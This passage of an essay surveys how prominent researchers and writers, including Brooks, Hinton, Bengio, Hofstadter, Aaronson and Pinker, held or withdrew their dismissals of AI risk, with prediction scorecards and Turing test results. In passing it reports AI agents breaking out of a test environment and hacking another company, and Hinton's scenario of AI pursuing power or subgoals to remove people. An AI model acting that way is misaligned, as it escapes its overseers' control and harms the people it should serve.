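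Yudkowsky gave more weight to the panellists' silence than to their answers. He saw little reason to trust their predictions about the coming decades if they could not say what AI would still be unable to do in two years. I think this inference is weaker than it looks, because a person can be unsure which small advances will come next and still have good reason to think a much larger one is distant.

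It is also harder to commit to a two-year forecast in front of colleagues than to agree with them about the distant future. Yudkowsky is the only source for the story, and he told it to support an argument.

### Etzioni's warning signs

In a February 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, Etzioni proposed something close to the alarm that Yudkowsky thought impossible. He named several developments that, if they happened, should make people start to worry about AGI. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists them.

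| Warning sign | Has it happened? | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI formulates learning problems automatically | Largely | AI agents can turn a plain request into data, training code and a test, though people usually choose the aim |
| Fully self-driving cars | In part | Taxis run without a driver in several US cities, with remote staff to help them |
| AI doctors | In part | AI reads scans and suggests diagnoses, mostly with a physician responsible |
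| Limited versions of the Turing test, such as Winograd schemas | Yes | Programs passed 90% in November 2019 |

In 2020 a person normally had to decide what a system should learn, collect examples and define what counted as a mistake. Etzioni's sign about learning problems referred to this work, which he saw as the part of machine learning that machines did not do. They now do much of it.

An AI system had scored 90% on the Winograd schemas three months before Etzioni's article appeared, and Sakaguchi's team worked at Etzioni's own institute. The schemas are therefore a poor canary, because either the warning had already come or Etzioni did not count 90% as passing.

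Etzioni's list of warning signs leaves out the full Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, because he thought machines would pass it too late for it to be a useful warning. Language models have since passed some versions of the test, while the self-driving cars and AI doctors on his list have only partly arrived. He seems to have expected the cars and doctors to come first.

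The forum post also argues that engineers would have to solve limited versions of the safety problem before anyone could deploy self-driving cars and AI doctors widely. If so, wide deployment of either would be evidence of better control as well as greater ability. Waymo's cars suggest that a company can make a capable machine fairly safe at one task, but the methods may not carry over to AGI.

By his own criteria, Etzioni should be more worried than he was in 2020, since every sign on the list has happened at least in part. His best-known work since then has been on a different danger, political deepfakes. In 2024 he launched TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit that helped people detect them. That shows he takes misuse of AI seriously, but not whether he still dismisses the risk of extinction. Even all four signs together wouldn't refute his 2014 argument about autonomy, because none of them requires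 a machine to set its own goals.

### Rodney Brooks's case for calm

Brooks directed MIT's AI laboratory, co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and led the work on Cog, the robot that Dreyfus and Dennett argued about in 1997. He answered the warnings of 2014 in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He told readers to relax because he thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI appearing in the next few hundred years.

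Brooks dismissed the risk because machines lacked specific abilities. He argued that to be a successful villain, a machine would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools that could out-manipulate people, and a deep enough understanding of humans to outwit them. He thought no machine came close. A Roomba, for example, could not tell a person from a chair and did not know that houses exist. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years.

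Brooks supported this with a study of 95 forecasts of human-level AI, in which experts did no better than anyone else and forecasts tended to put it 15 to 25 years away. He concluded that nobody knows when it will arrive, which is as good a reason to distrust his own estimate of centuries as it is to distrust forecasts of twenty years.

MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) praised Brooks for dispelling myths about current AI, but complained that the public debate had come to focus on what people associate with the word "AI" instead of on Bostrom's claims. Brooks was arguing against the idea that machines will want to hurt people, while Bostrom's argument was that a machine could be dangerous even if it was pursuing some other goal.

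In September 2017, Brooks (2017) argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing, so a disaster through misaligned values could not happen. His argument does not depend on machines being weak. It has a gap, though, since a machine could understand that people object to what it is doing and carry on.

In the same essay he dismissed the idea that AI would soon improve itself. He wrote that no program could understand one page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. Like Dreyfus on chess, he used the limits of the programs of his time as evidence about the future, and chose a task that AI could soon do. AI systems now write and repair whole programs.

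### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to score them every January until 2050. Few others in this debate have made their views so easy to check. In his latest review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that the predictions had held up pretty well and that he had been a little too optimistic overall.

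| Prediction from 2018 | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 |
| Conversational agent that keeps long-term context | Lab demo no earlier than 2023, in use 2025 | Chatbots converse fluently; Brooks says they lack the long-term context |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo runs such a service in San Francisco, with remote human help |
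| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demo no earlier than 2026 | No demo by mid-2026, according to Brooks |
| Robot that takes a parcel from a van to inside the front door | Lab demo no earlier than 2025 | No plausible demo by mid-2026, according to Brooks |
| Robot that gives the elderly several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Nothing close |

His best prediction was about the next big thing, which he said would rest on work already published. The paper behind today's language models had indeed appeared in June 2017, though he admits he had no idea the next big thing would be language models. His score is still a bit generous, because he had predicted something beyond deep learning and, as he explains in his scorecard, language models are a form of deep learning.

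Driverless taxis are the most awkward case for Brooks, because Waymo's cars already carry passengers around San Francisco without a driver, years before 2032. In 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing" for events that look like what he said would take longer but fall short of what companies had promised. He points out that remote staff advise the cars and that gig workers go out to close doors that passengers leave open. When a power cut in December 2025 put out the traffic lights, so many cars sent requests for human confirmation at once that they blocked junctions. Brooks has a reasonable case for discounting the taxis, though a passenger in one might feel that his prediction had failed.

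The form of Brooks's predictions also helps him, since "no earlier than 2028" is correct even if progress stops altogether. He acknowledges this about his dates for people on Mars, which he now thinks were wildly optimistic but expects to mark as "not wrong". A list of mostly such dates mainly tests whether he was too pessimistic, so he deserves credit for also reporting where he was too optimistic.

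One of those is about conversation. Brooks says he was too optimistic about an agent with long-term context, because language models have no lasting memory beyond the text they are given. That is a harsh assessment of the models, since by January 2026 ChatGPT could save details about its users and draw on their earlier conversations, although it did not learn continuously as Brooks would like.

### Robots in the home

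Brooks's doubts about robots have held up best. Brooks (2026) reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that by the middle of the year nobody had demonstrated a robot that could cope with the steps and clutter of an ordinary home. Companies film their humanoids in tidy sets with wide walkways and no people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot* that Brooks has called Elon Musk's vision of humanoid assistants "pure fantasy thinking". Brooks has a commercial interest in the question, since he runs a company that makes a different sort of robot, but he has also put more robots into homes than almost anyone.

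The panellist who named the dishwasher therefore had a stronger case than the one who named Winograd schemas. Handling dishes requires a sense of touch and force. Text does not supply that sense, and Brooks thinks today's training methods mostly ignore it.

In 2014 Brooks wrote that a dangerous machine would need dexterous hands "and/or other tools". A system that works through computers has many other tools, since it can write software, send messages and pay people to do things. The slow progress of robot hands makes some disasters harder to bring about, especially those in which machines must run factories and power stations without people, but it does little to prevent disasters that start with software.

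### Whether Brooks's view of risk has moved

When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Brooks, in *What Will Transformers Transform?*, repeated the advice he had given that January, which began "Calm down people". He expected neither super-powerful AI nor the end of the world soon. He argued that people who see a machine do one task well wrongly assume it has the broader competence of a person who can do that task, and that AI had already been through many rounds of hype. He had made both arguments in 2017, so his dismissal had not changed.

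He had been right to discount the earlier waves of excitement, but he wondered whether he was now wrong, just "a grumpy old guy" matching patterns, and said that time would tell. The question was fair, because someone who discounts every wave will be right until one is justified, and the record of past hype cannot be used to tell which one that will be.

Since then he has conceded a good deal about AI's ability with language. In a 2025 interview, Newsweek's *The Myth Buster*, he called the way language models generate text "astonishing" and doubted that most people ten years earlier would have believed it possible. He still thought they had no grasp of what is true and would need human oversight. Brooks (2025) denied that AI was about to eliminate coding as a job or replace scientists. A year later he wrote that coding assistants had made real progress in a narrow field.

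He does have worries that don't involve losing control of the future. He expects large amounts of deliberate misinformation, thinks it is unsafe to stand near walking humanoid robots, and wants companies to constrain language models with other software before releasing them.

Brooks's recent writing is mostly about timelines. His August 2026 essay, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that new technologies take decades of large-scale use to reshape an economy. A reply beneath it, apparently his, tells a reader that "this time is different" is the usual mistake. That may be right about economies, but it is less reassuring about loss of control, which could happen before every business adopts the technology. Brooks also notes in the essay that another copy of software costs nothing to make.

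## Fluent conversation, 2020 to 2023: researchers who withdrew their dismissals

After GPT-4 came out, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Douglas Hofstadter gave up their earlier views of AI's risks within the same few months, and each said he had been wrong about how far off human-level AI was. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had changed his mind a little earlier, and the writer Dylan Matthews explained his change in 2026. Most of them were reacting to AI that could hold a conversation. Rodney Brooks did not change his view of the risk after GPT-4's release.

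### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

In June 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion adjustable numbers, after training it on a large part of the internet. GPT-3 continued whatever a user typed, so to get an answer, people had to write something that an answer would naturally follow. Given a few examples, it could also translate or do simple sums, although nobody had programmed it to do either.

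ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. OpenAI had paid people to write good replies and to rank the model's replies, then trained the model to produce the kind they preferred. ChatGPT answered questions instead of just continuing the user's text, and anyone could try it free on a website. GPT-4, a much more reliable model, came out in March 2023. Google had a comparable model, PaLM, but gave few outsiders access to it until that spring.

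The journalist Robert Wright interviewed Hinton about neural networks in 1983. In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, Wright (2026) recalls assuming, like most people in AI then, that a machine would need word meanings explained to it before it could use language well. Language models instead learn how words relate to one another from text alone, without being given definitions. They became fluent without the written rules of everyday understanding that Dreyfus had said nobody could supply.

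### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then has to say which is which. He forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this version with 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people recruited online. The interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which one they thought was human. The software delayed the AI system's messages according to their length, so that speed would not give it away. Jones and Bergen tested two of the language models both with a bare instruction to seem human and with the persona of an introverted young person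 who used slang and knew internet culture. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules.

| System | Picked as the human, overall | Students | Online recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
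| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Over 1,023 games, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human significantly more often than they chose the real person. Random guessing would have picked the machine half the time. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 still met Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time, since they were right 64% of the time.

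The scores are weaker evidence of intelligence than Turing hoped. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried either. GPT-4o was far more capable than ELIZA but did no better, because it sounded like a helpful, knowledgeable assistant rather than a student. Jones and Bergen say the test measures whether a machine can stand in for a person unnoticed, and so whether it can deceive people.

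Other versions of the test have given similar results. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), an earlier experiment by the same pair, participants spoke to one witness at a time and judged GPT-4 human in 54% of cases. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) repeated the test in Finnish, which its authors expected to be harder for the machine. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of the 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

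### The bet between Kapor and Kurzweil

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $20,000 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). Kapor argued that people draw on having a body and a life, and that a machine without either could not keep imitating a person.

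The bet is still open because its conditions are much stricter than Jones and Bergen's. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) requires three judges to interview the computer and three people for two hours each. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human and rank as high for humanness as at least two of the people. Two hours gives a judge time to try the odd questions that worked best in San Diego. Forecasters answering *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) have put the chance that Kurzweil wins at about 85%.

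Jones and Bergen reported their result two years after Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter changed their minds. In 2023 all three were relying largely on their own impressions of the models.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton worked on neural networks through decades when most of the field had given up on them. He always believed machines could become intelligent, but until 2023 he thought this was 30 to 50 years away. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat" and that the risks had looked "a long way off and not certain".

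Hinton gave two reasons for changing his mind. For years he had told people that it would be a long time before AI could explain why a joke was funny, and he treated this as a litmus test, but then PaLM explained one. He had also assumed for almost his whole career that brains were better than the networks he built to imitate them. He came to think that digital intelligence might be the better kind, because thousands of copies of a network can each learn something different and share it all at once, whereas people have to pass on knowledge slowly, by talking. He told an interviewer that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023), and he cut his estimate of how long that would take to between five and 20 years.

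Hinton's earlier calm depended on how far off he thought human-level AI was. In a 2015 New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom, Hinton said he expected it no sooner than 2070. He also remarked that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He already thought trouble was likely if such machines arrived, so only his estimate of when they would arrive had to change.

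He accepts the rest of Bostrom's argument too. In 2023 he compared an AI system seeking power to a baby who learns to control its mother by repeatedly dropping a spoon for her to pick up. He was still making this argument in September 2026. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his warning that AI might derive subgoals that made it "want to get rid of people".

Hinton has been less consistent about the size of the risk. In May 2023 he didn't want to give a number, and when pressed he offered 50% as a "very sloppy" way of saying that nobody knew. Later that year he said about 10%, and afterwards he raised it. In a BBC interview in September 2026 he called 10% not unreasonable and 1% silly, and thought the catastrophe might come within ten years, according to 凤凰网's Chinese report, *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026). A month later he put the risk at 10% to 20% over the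 coming decades.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that the scientist who gave this number had no science behind it. Hinton answered that he only meant to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, not to make a prediction. He added, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), that nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of rolling over. I think Huang is right that the number doesn't come from science. Hinton also says that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, so it's hard to see how he can rule out 1%. But his practical point holds even at 1%, because that would still be far too high a risk for a car.

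### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and LeCun for their work on deep learning. In early 2015 he told Popular Science that people did not realise how primitive AI systems were. He said researchers would be baffled if they could soon build a machine as intelligent as a mouse. He thought fear of AI was out of proportion because the machines were so weak, so his was clearly a dependent dismissal.

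Yoshua Bengio changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT came out. In spring 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and then the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranks the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July he told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, which he had once thought decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or decades.

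The next month Bengio published a blog essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, about why he had resisted for so long. He had known the arguments for years without taking them to heart. He wrote that researchers want to feel that their work does good, which makes it hard for them to accept that their work might end in disaster.

If he is right about himself, he was calm partly because he doubted the machines' abilities and partly because that doubt gave him a respectable excuse not to think about something unpleasant. The 2015 interview confirms that he had this doubt, and he changed his view of the danger within months of ChatGPT removing it.

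Bengio has accepted the whole argument and now works on the control problem. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that makes predictions and explains without having goals of its own. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, whose second edition came out in February 2026. In January 2026 he told Fortune that his research at LawZero had made him much more optimistic. He still thinks the danger is serious, but he is more hopeful that it has a technical solution.

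### Douglas Hofstadter

In 1979, Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. He was wrong, and has said so, but he went on doubting that machines understood anything.

In June 2022, Hofstadter described in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* how he and a colleague had asked GPT-3 nonsense questions. GPT-3 answered that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that Egypt's second crossing of the Golden Gate Bridge was in October 2017. He called these answers "cluelessly clueless", because GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. The test was harsher than it looked because GPT-3 continued text in the style it was given, so a list of serious questions made serious answers more likely. Other users found that it could reject absurd questions if they stated in the prompt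 that this was allowed.

A year later, in a podcast interview with Kim (*Doug Hofstadter*), he was frightened. He had expected that nothing would even approach a human mind for hundreds of years, and because the goal was so distant, he said, "I wasn't worried about it". He attributed the change to a series of advances: Deep Blue, the Go programs, machine translation, and then systems that could answer hard questions and write poetry. He thought machines might overtake people in five years or in twenty, and that the end of humanity was "certainly conceivable".

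This is another dependent dismissal, and Hofstadter withdrew it. But his fear differs somewhat from Bostrom's. He was horrified that people might come to matter as little beside the new machines as cockroaches do beside people, and he said little about goals or control. He even said that handing over to machines might be all right if it took hundreds of years. Under Bostrom's argument, a machine with the wrong goal is just as dangerous if it arrives slowly.

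Hofstadter's change was also less sudden than the two interviews make it look. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and his former student, writes in a 2019 book that he told a room of Google engineers in May 2014 that he was terrified. In the 1990s, an audience at a leading music school had mistaken a program's mazurka for Chopin, and he hated to think that a few tricks might reproduce what he loved most. So he was already afraid when he wrote the calm article of 2022, though readers could not have told this from the article.

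Since 2023 Hofstadter has again written scornfully about what the models produce. In July of that year he called GPT-4's attempt to write in his voice "a travesty", according to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023). In a 2025 letter, which the AI critic Gary Marcus published in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, Hofstadter told a reader that chatbots' musings about their own consciousness were "empty and flat". The letter is about whether the machines have minds and does not mention danger, so his position on the risks in 2026 is unclear. He could think that chatbots are glib and still believe that their successors will overtake us.

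### Scott Aaronson

Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, discussed AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky in a 2009 podcast. He said he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that his uncertainty about when it would arrive was "in the exponent" and it might take thousands of years.

Aaronson withdrew his dismissal in December 2023, writing in *On being wrong about AI* that he should have considered more seriously that AI might transform civilisation within a decade. He had changed his mind during the pandemic, when GPT-3 convinced him that much more was coming, and he then took a temporary post at OpenAI to work on safety. In his defence, he pointed out that Yudkowsky hadn't expected progress to come from simply making neural networks bigger either. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, agreed in a comment that the theory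 of the time had suggested such progress should be impossible.

Aaronson thinks his real mistake was to demand proof only from people who said that the world would change. He believed he was being radically uncertain, but in practice he assumed that things would stay as they were. If he had spread his uncertainty about when superhuman AI would arrive evenly over powers of ten, from ten years to ten thousand, he would have seen a one-in-three chance of it arriving within a century. That is good reason to think about it now, even if it might also take thousands of years.

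He has not accepted the whole case for alarm, however. He gave a 2% chance to the classic scenario in which a superintelligent machine destroys humanity while pursuing some goal, such as making paperclips. He joked that this was the geometric mean of the roughly 50% his most worried friends would consider sane and the roughly 0.1% everyone else would. He thought AI was much more likely to play some part in an existential catastrophe alongside war, disease or bad leaders.

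His low figure partly reflects his argument in an earlier post that education has improved what people want as well as what they can do, so a much more intelligent machine might have better goals too. One reader replied that Germany had some of the world's best universities right up to the Nazi takeover. Advances in AI's abilities do not resolve this disagreement, because both sides are talking about very capable minds.

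By 2026 Aaronson no longer doubted AI's abilities. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that AI now outperforms most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge. He noted that nobody had needed to build in self-reference, which Hofstadter's books had led him and many other readers to think was the secret of intelligence. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that many of the smartest people he knew expected the end of the known world in 12 to 18 months. He did not say whether he agreed with them or give a new estimate of the risk.

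### Dylan Matthews

In 2015, while a journalist at Vox, Matthews went to a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He expected to hear about malaria nets but found everyone talking about AI. He worried in an article that the movement was neglecting the poor for what he now calls "speculative concerns about a technology that didn't exist".

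In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews wrote in 2026 that "I was wrong to dismiss it". He was impressed by eleven years of progress and by what the people he met at the conference had gone on to do. Chris Olah had co-founded Anthropic, and Amanda Askell had shaped the character of its model Claude. Matthews names no single conversation or product that changed his mind.

He also explains why he got it wrong. He had thought that if the danger were real, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements about it, as climate scientists do, and insurers would be preparing for it. He had also distrusted any argument that took much imagination to follow. Computer scientists did issue such a statement in 2023, but anyone who had waited for it had lost eight years by then.

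Only part of the 2015 article depended on AI being far off, though. Matthews also objected to the reasoning that a tiny chance of saving an astronomical number of future people outweighs helping people alive now. He wrote that a wizard could use the same logic to demand ten dollars for a spell against extinction. Advances in AI can't refute that objection, but it matters much less once the chance is no longer tiny, as with Hinton's 10%.

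Matthews now takes the subject seriously but has changed his mind about little else. He says his mistake was ruling the possibility out, not disagreeing with any particular estimate of the danger. He also says that the people who were right about AI's importance disagree about the risk. He remains extremely sceptical of forecasts that the economy will grow by 30% a year, and doubts that AI will be running robot factories in the desert soon.

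Matthews now trusts the people who worried early much more, partly because some of them have forecast so well. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford predicted the course of AI in 2025 quite accurately, though they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. This is good evidence that they understand how fast AI is improving. It is weaker evidence about whether people will lose control of AI, which their forecasts did not test. Matthews also has a stake in the matter, since he now works for the funder once called Open Philanthropy, which pays for a great deal of AI safety work, as he discloses in the essay.

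### Were they carried away by good prose?

People have attributed minds to chatbots since 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA and was disturbed by how readily its users confided in it. Sceptics can say that something similar happened in 2023. Hinton was shaken by an AI's explanation of a joke and told Lazarus that he had not slept properly for months. Hofstadter said he was more depressed than he had been for a very long time. Mitchell was in the room in 2014 when Hofstadter told Google's engineers that he was terrified, and she left puzzled by his terror. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she was still explaining why AI doesn't "think" or "reason" as people do and asking for better ways to measure it.

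The objection fits Hofstadter best. His opinion of the models' writing went from awe to scorn within weeks, and by 2025 he was warning a reader about the "Eliza effect". It doesn't fit Matthews, who had years to think it over, or Aaronson, who changed his mind before ChatGPT existed, while people were ridiculing him for taking GPT-3 seriously. It explains only half of Hinton's change. His argument that digital copies can pool what they learn would be just as strong if PaLM had never explained a joke. A mood would also probably have passed by now, but Hinton has held his view for more than three years. In 2026 he was pointing to AI agents that had broken out of their test environment and hacked another company, which is evidence about what machines do rather than how well they write.

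Wright replies differently, arguing that the surprise itself is a reason for concern, because abilities that nobody planned show how poorly people understand these systems. His main example is the ability to work out what others are thinking. The psychologist Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3 answered 40% of a set of standard questions about this correctly and GPT-4 answered 95%. Some of this evidence is weak, since another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, showed that small changes to such questions could make a model from the same period fail. Wright says he was convinced after ChatGPT gave a good answer about jealousy in a classroom, which is the kind of evidence the sceptics distrust. His argument is stronger for computer programming, which language models also learned without anyone planning it, because it is easy to check whether the code works.

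Feelings can also keep people from worrying. Bengio thinks his wish to feel good about his work stopped him from facing the arguments, and Matthews says he fancied himself a "grumpy empiricist". Anyone who counts feelings against the people who became afraid in 2023 should also count them against those who were unafraid in 2015.

Not everyone who was surprised by fluent text was frightened by it. Ernest Davis, one of the inventors of the Winograd Schema Challenge, commented under Aaronson's post that he had not foreseen the boom in 2010, 2016 or even 2019. He still saw much greater dangers elsewhere and gave a less than 1% chance that AI would be the main cause of an apocalypse in the next 200 years, though he admitted that his predictions weren't worth much. The same surprise alarmed Hinton, who already doubted that people could control anything smarter than themselves.

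## Fluent conversation: Pinker, Chomsky and Bender since 2019

Three well-known scholars of language did not come to share Hinton's fear after machines learned to hold a conversation. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, doubted that bigger language models would stop making silly mistakes. The linguist Noam Chomsky thought that such models could not learn what people know about grammar. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, denied that they could learn what words mean. All three underestimated the models, but that doesn't settle whether they were wrong about the danger.

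Pinker has the fullest record of the three. He wrote about dangerous robots in the 1990s, and in autumn 2026 he and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued publicly about Pinker's past claims.

### Pinker's reasons in 2018

In *How the Mind Works* (1997), Pinker asked why anyone would need Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must not harm people, when they could just never order the robot to do harm. He thought people expect clever machines to be ruthless because the clever beings they know best evolved by competing with one another. He made the argument again in a short essay for the website Edge in January 2015, a few months after Bostrom's book came out.

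*Enlightenment Now* (2018), his defence of the idea of progress, added several more reasons.

| Reason in *Enlightenment Now* | What it concerns | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI programs are brittle and do only what they were set up to do | Capability | One program that does many things nobody set it up for |
| General intelligence is barely a coherent idea, since intelligence is a collection of gadgets | Nature of intelligence | Many abilities that rise together in the same system |
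| Knowledge comes from testing ideas against the world, so faster thinking can't bring omniscience | Nature of intelligence | Much faster progress in sciences that need experiments |
| An AI able to conquer the world would understand what people meant by their orders | Nature of intelligence | A system that understands an order and does harm anyway |
| Being smart does not bring a wish to dominate | Motive | Systems that seek control without being told to |
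| An AI could do little without human cooperation | Partly capability | Systems that recruit people, or manage without them |
| Engineers test machines before they trust them | Engineering practice | Companies that hand over control faster than they test |
| Constant warnings of doom make people fatalistic | Effect of the warnings | Evidence about people, whatever machines do |

Only the doubt in the first row is purely about what machines can do. Pinker called the AI systems of the 2010s idiot savants, citing a captioning program that described a photograph of an impending plane crash as a plane parked on the tarmac. He expected programs to get better, but saw no sign of a machine improving itself explosively. He also wrote that he knew of no projects to build an AGI, although DeepMind's founders had been saying for years that this was their aim.

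His point about engineers relied partly on Stuart Russell's remark that nobody in civil engineering talks about building bridges "that don't fall down". Russell meant that AI researchers should think about safety in the same way.

To support his claim about fatalism, Pinker cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most of the respondents who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that people should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love. In *A detailed critique of one section of Steven Pinker's chapter “Existential Threats”*, Torres (2018) replied that writers on these risks had considered such effects and also stress how good the future could be. Either way, the survey is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

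Pinker was a decent judge of machines in general. In *The Language Instinct* (1994), he predicted that intelligent devices would threaten stock analysts and petrochemical engineers well before gardeners and cooks. Language models now do office work while robots still struggle in ordinary kitchens, so that prediction looks good, though he also thought receptionists were safe.

### Trophies on a table, 2022

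In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay for a 2019 collection, Pinker argued that disaster scenarios are easy to imagine and draw on psychological biases. He gave his detailed views on language models three years later. In the first half of 2022, he discussed GPT-3 by email with Alexander, Aaronson, Hofstadter, Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. They disagreed about whether making such models bigger would eventually be enough for them to do all the intellectual work that people do. Aaronson then published an essay by Pinker, his own response and Pinker's reply in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022).

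Marcus and Davis had collected blunders by the models. In one question, Marcus asked how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. According to Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not do such sums. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes.

Pinker's verdict was "Perhaps, though I doubt it". He thought the models lacked a world model, an internal picture of how things work, and that huge amounts of text could at best make up for this. He doubted a particular method, since he also mentioned alternatives, such as adding a database of knowledge and explicit reasoning.

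He wrote in advance that even if each new model avoided the last one's blunders, this would not show that human language works like GPT or that AGI was near. He had in effect treated such a success as almost no evidence for either claim before anyone achieved it, so critics can't fairly accuse him of discounting it afterwards.

Pinker had good evidence on the first of those two questions, and better chatbots have not changed it, because a machine can converse as well as a person and still have learned to do it in a quite different way. GPT-3 learned from about half a trillion words, which Pinker equated to 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak fairly well after three years. Hearing children of deaf parents do not pick up spoken language from radio and television, but a language model learns from text without anyone to interact with. A partly trained GPT also does not produce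 anything like baby talk.

Pinker's claims about usefulness were less accurate. He wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or to write an article or legal brief, except to show off how well it could fake one. Startups were already selling tools built on GPT-3 for answering email and writing articles. Within a year, two New York lawyers had filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and a judge fined them. So people did want to use the models for such work, though the lawyers' case supported Pinker's doubts about their reliability.

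In the essay, he also conceded that GPT-3 and similar systems had refuted his intuitions about what an enormous trained network could do. This was five months before ChatGPT came out, but he didn't think the concession was relevant to the danger. Hofstadter, who was also more struck by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities, told the group that he was terrified of how powerful its successors would become.

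### Aaronson's faster Einstein

Pinker's essay gave a reason not to worry that didn't depend on GPT-3's mistakes. He defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". By that definition, a basketball tactic that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, so people will build "just better and better gadgets" rather than an all-powerful superintelligence.

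Aaronson admitted he had no definition of general intelligence, but thought he didn't need one. He imagined a computer simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron at a thousand times normal speed. If it knew everything Einstein knew in 1904, it would find special relativity in hours and general relativity a few days later. Thousands of such minds, modelled on different scientists and writers, would soon leave the original humans with little intellectual work to do. He argued that most people would call these minds superintelligent, so the only remaining question is whether anyone can build something comparable.

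Pinker answered that Einstein's brilliance did not extend beyond his own field. In the early 1950s Einstein had said that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, and a faster machine would only give such advice sooner. Pinker added that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster barely helps. Scientists also have to wait for particle accelerators and clinical trials, however quickly they think.

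Aaronson had a good reply to the point about search. The simulated Einstein already has Einstein's gift for looking in the right place, and the extra speed comes on top of that. Pinker's point about experiments is stronger, and the mathematical proofs that AI systems found in 2026 do not refute it, since proofs don't require experiments. But his point is less reassuring about loss of control, because a system could outmanoeuvre people using present-day science, just as a general can win a war without discovering new physics.

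In 2022, Pinker listed mass unemployment, unfair sorting of people by their data, and systems that help people deceive others as risks of AI. He expected a different mix of policies and technical fixes to deal with each, as with falls, fires and drownings. He rejected the idea that one theory of safety could cover them all, or that a tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination".

### Mabel at noon, 2023

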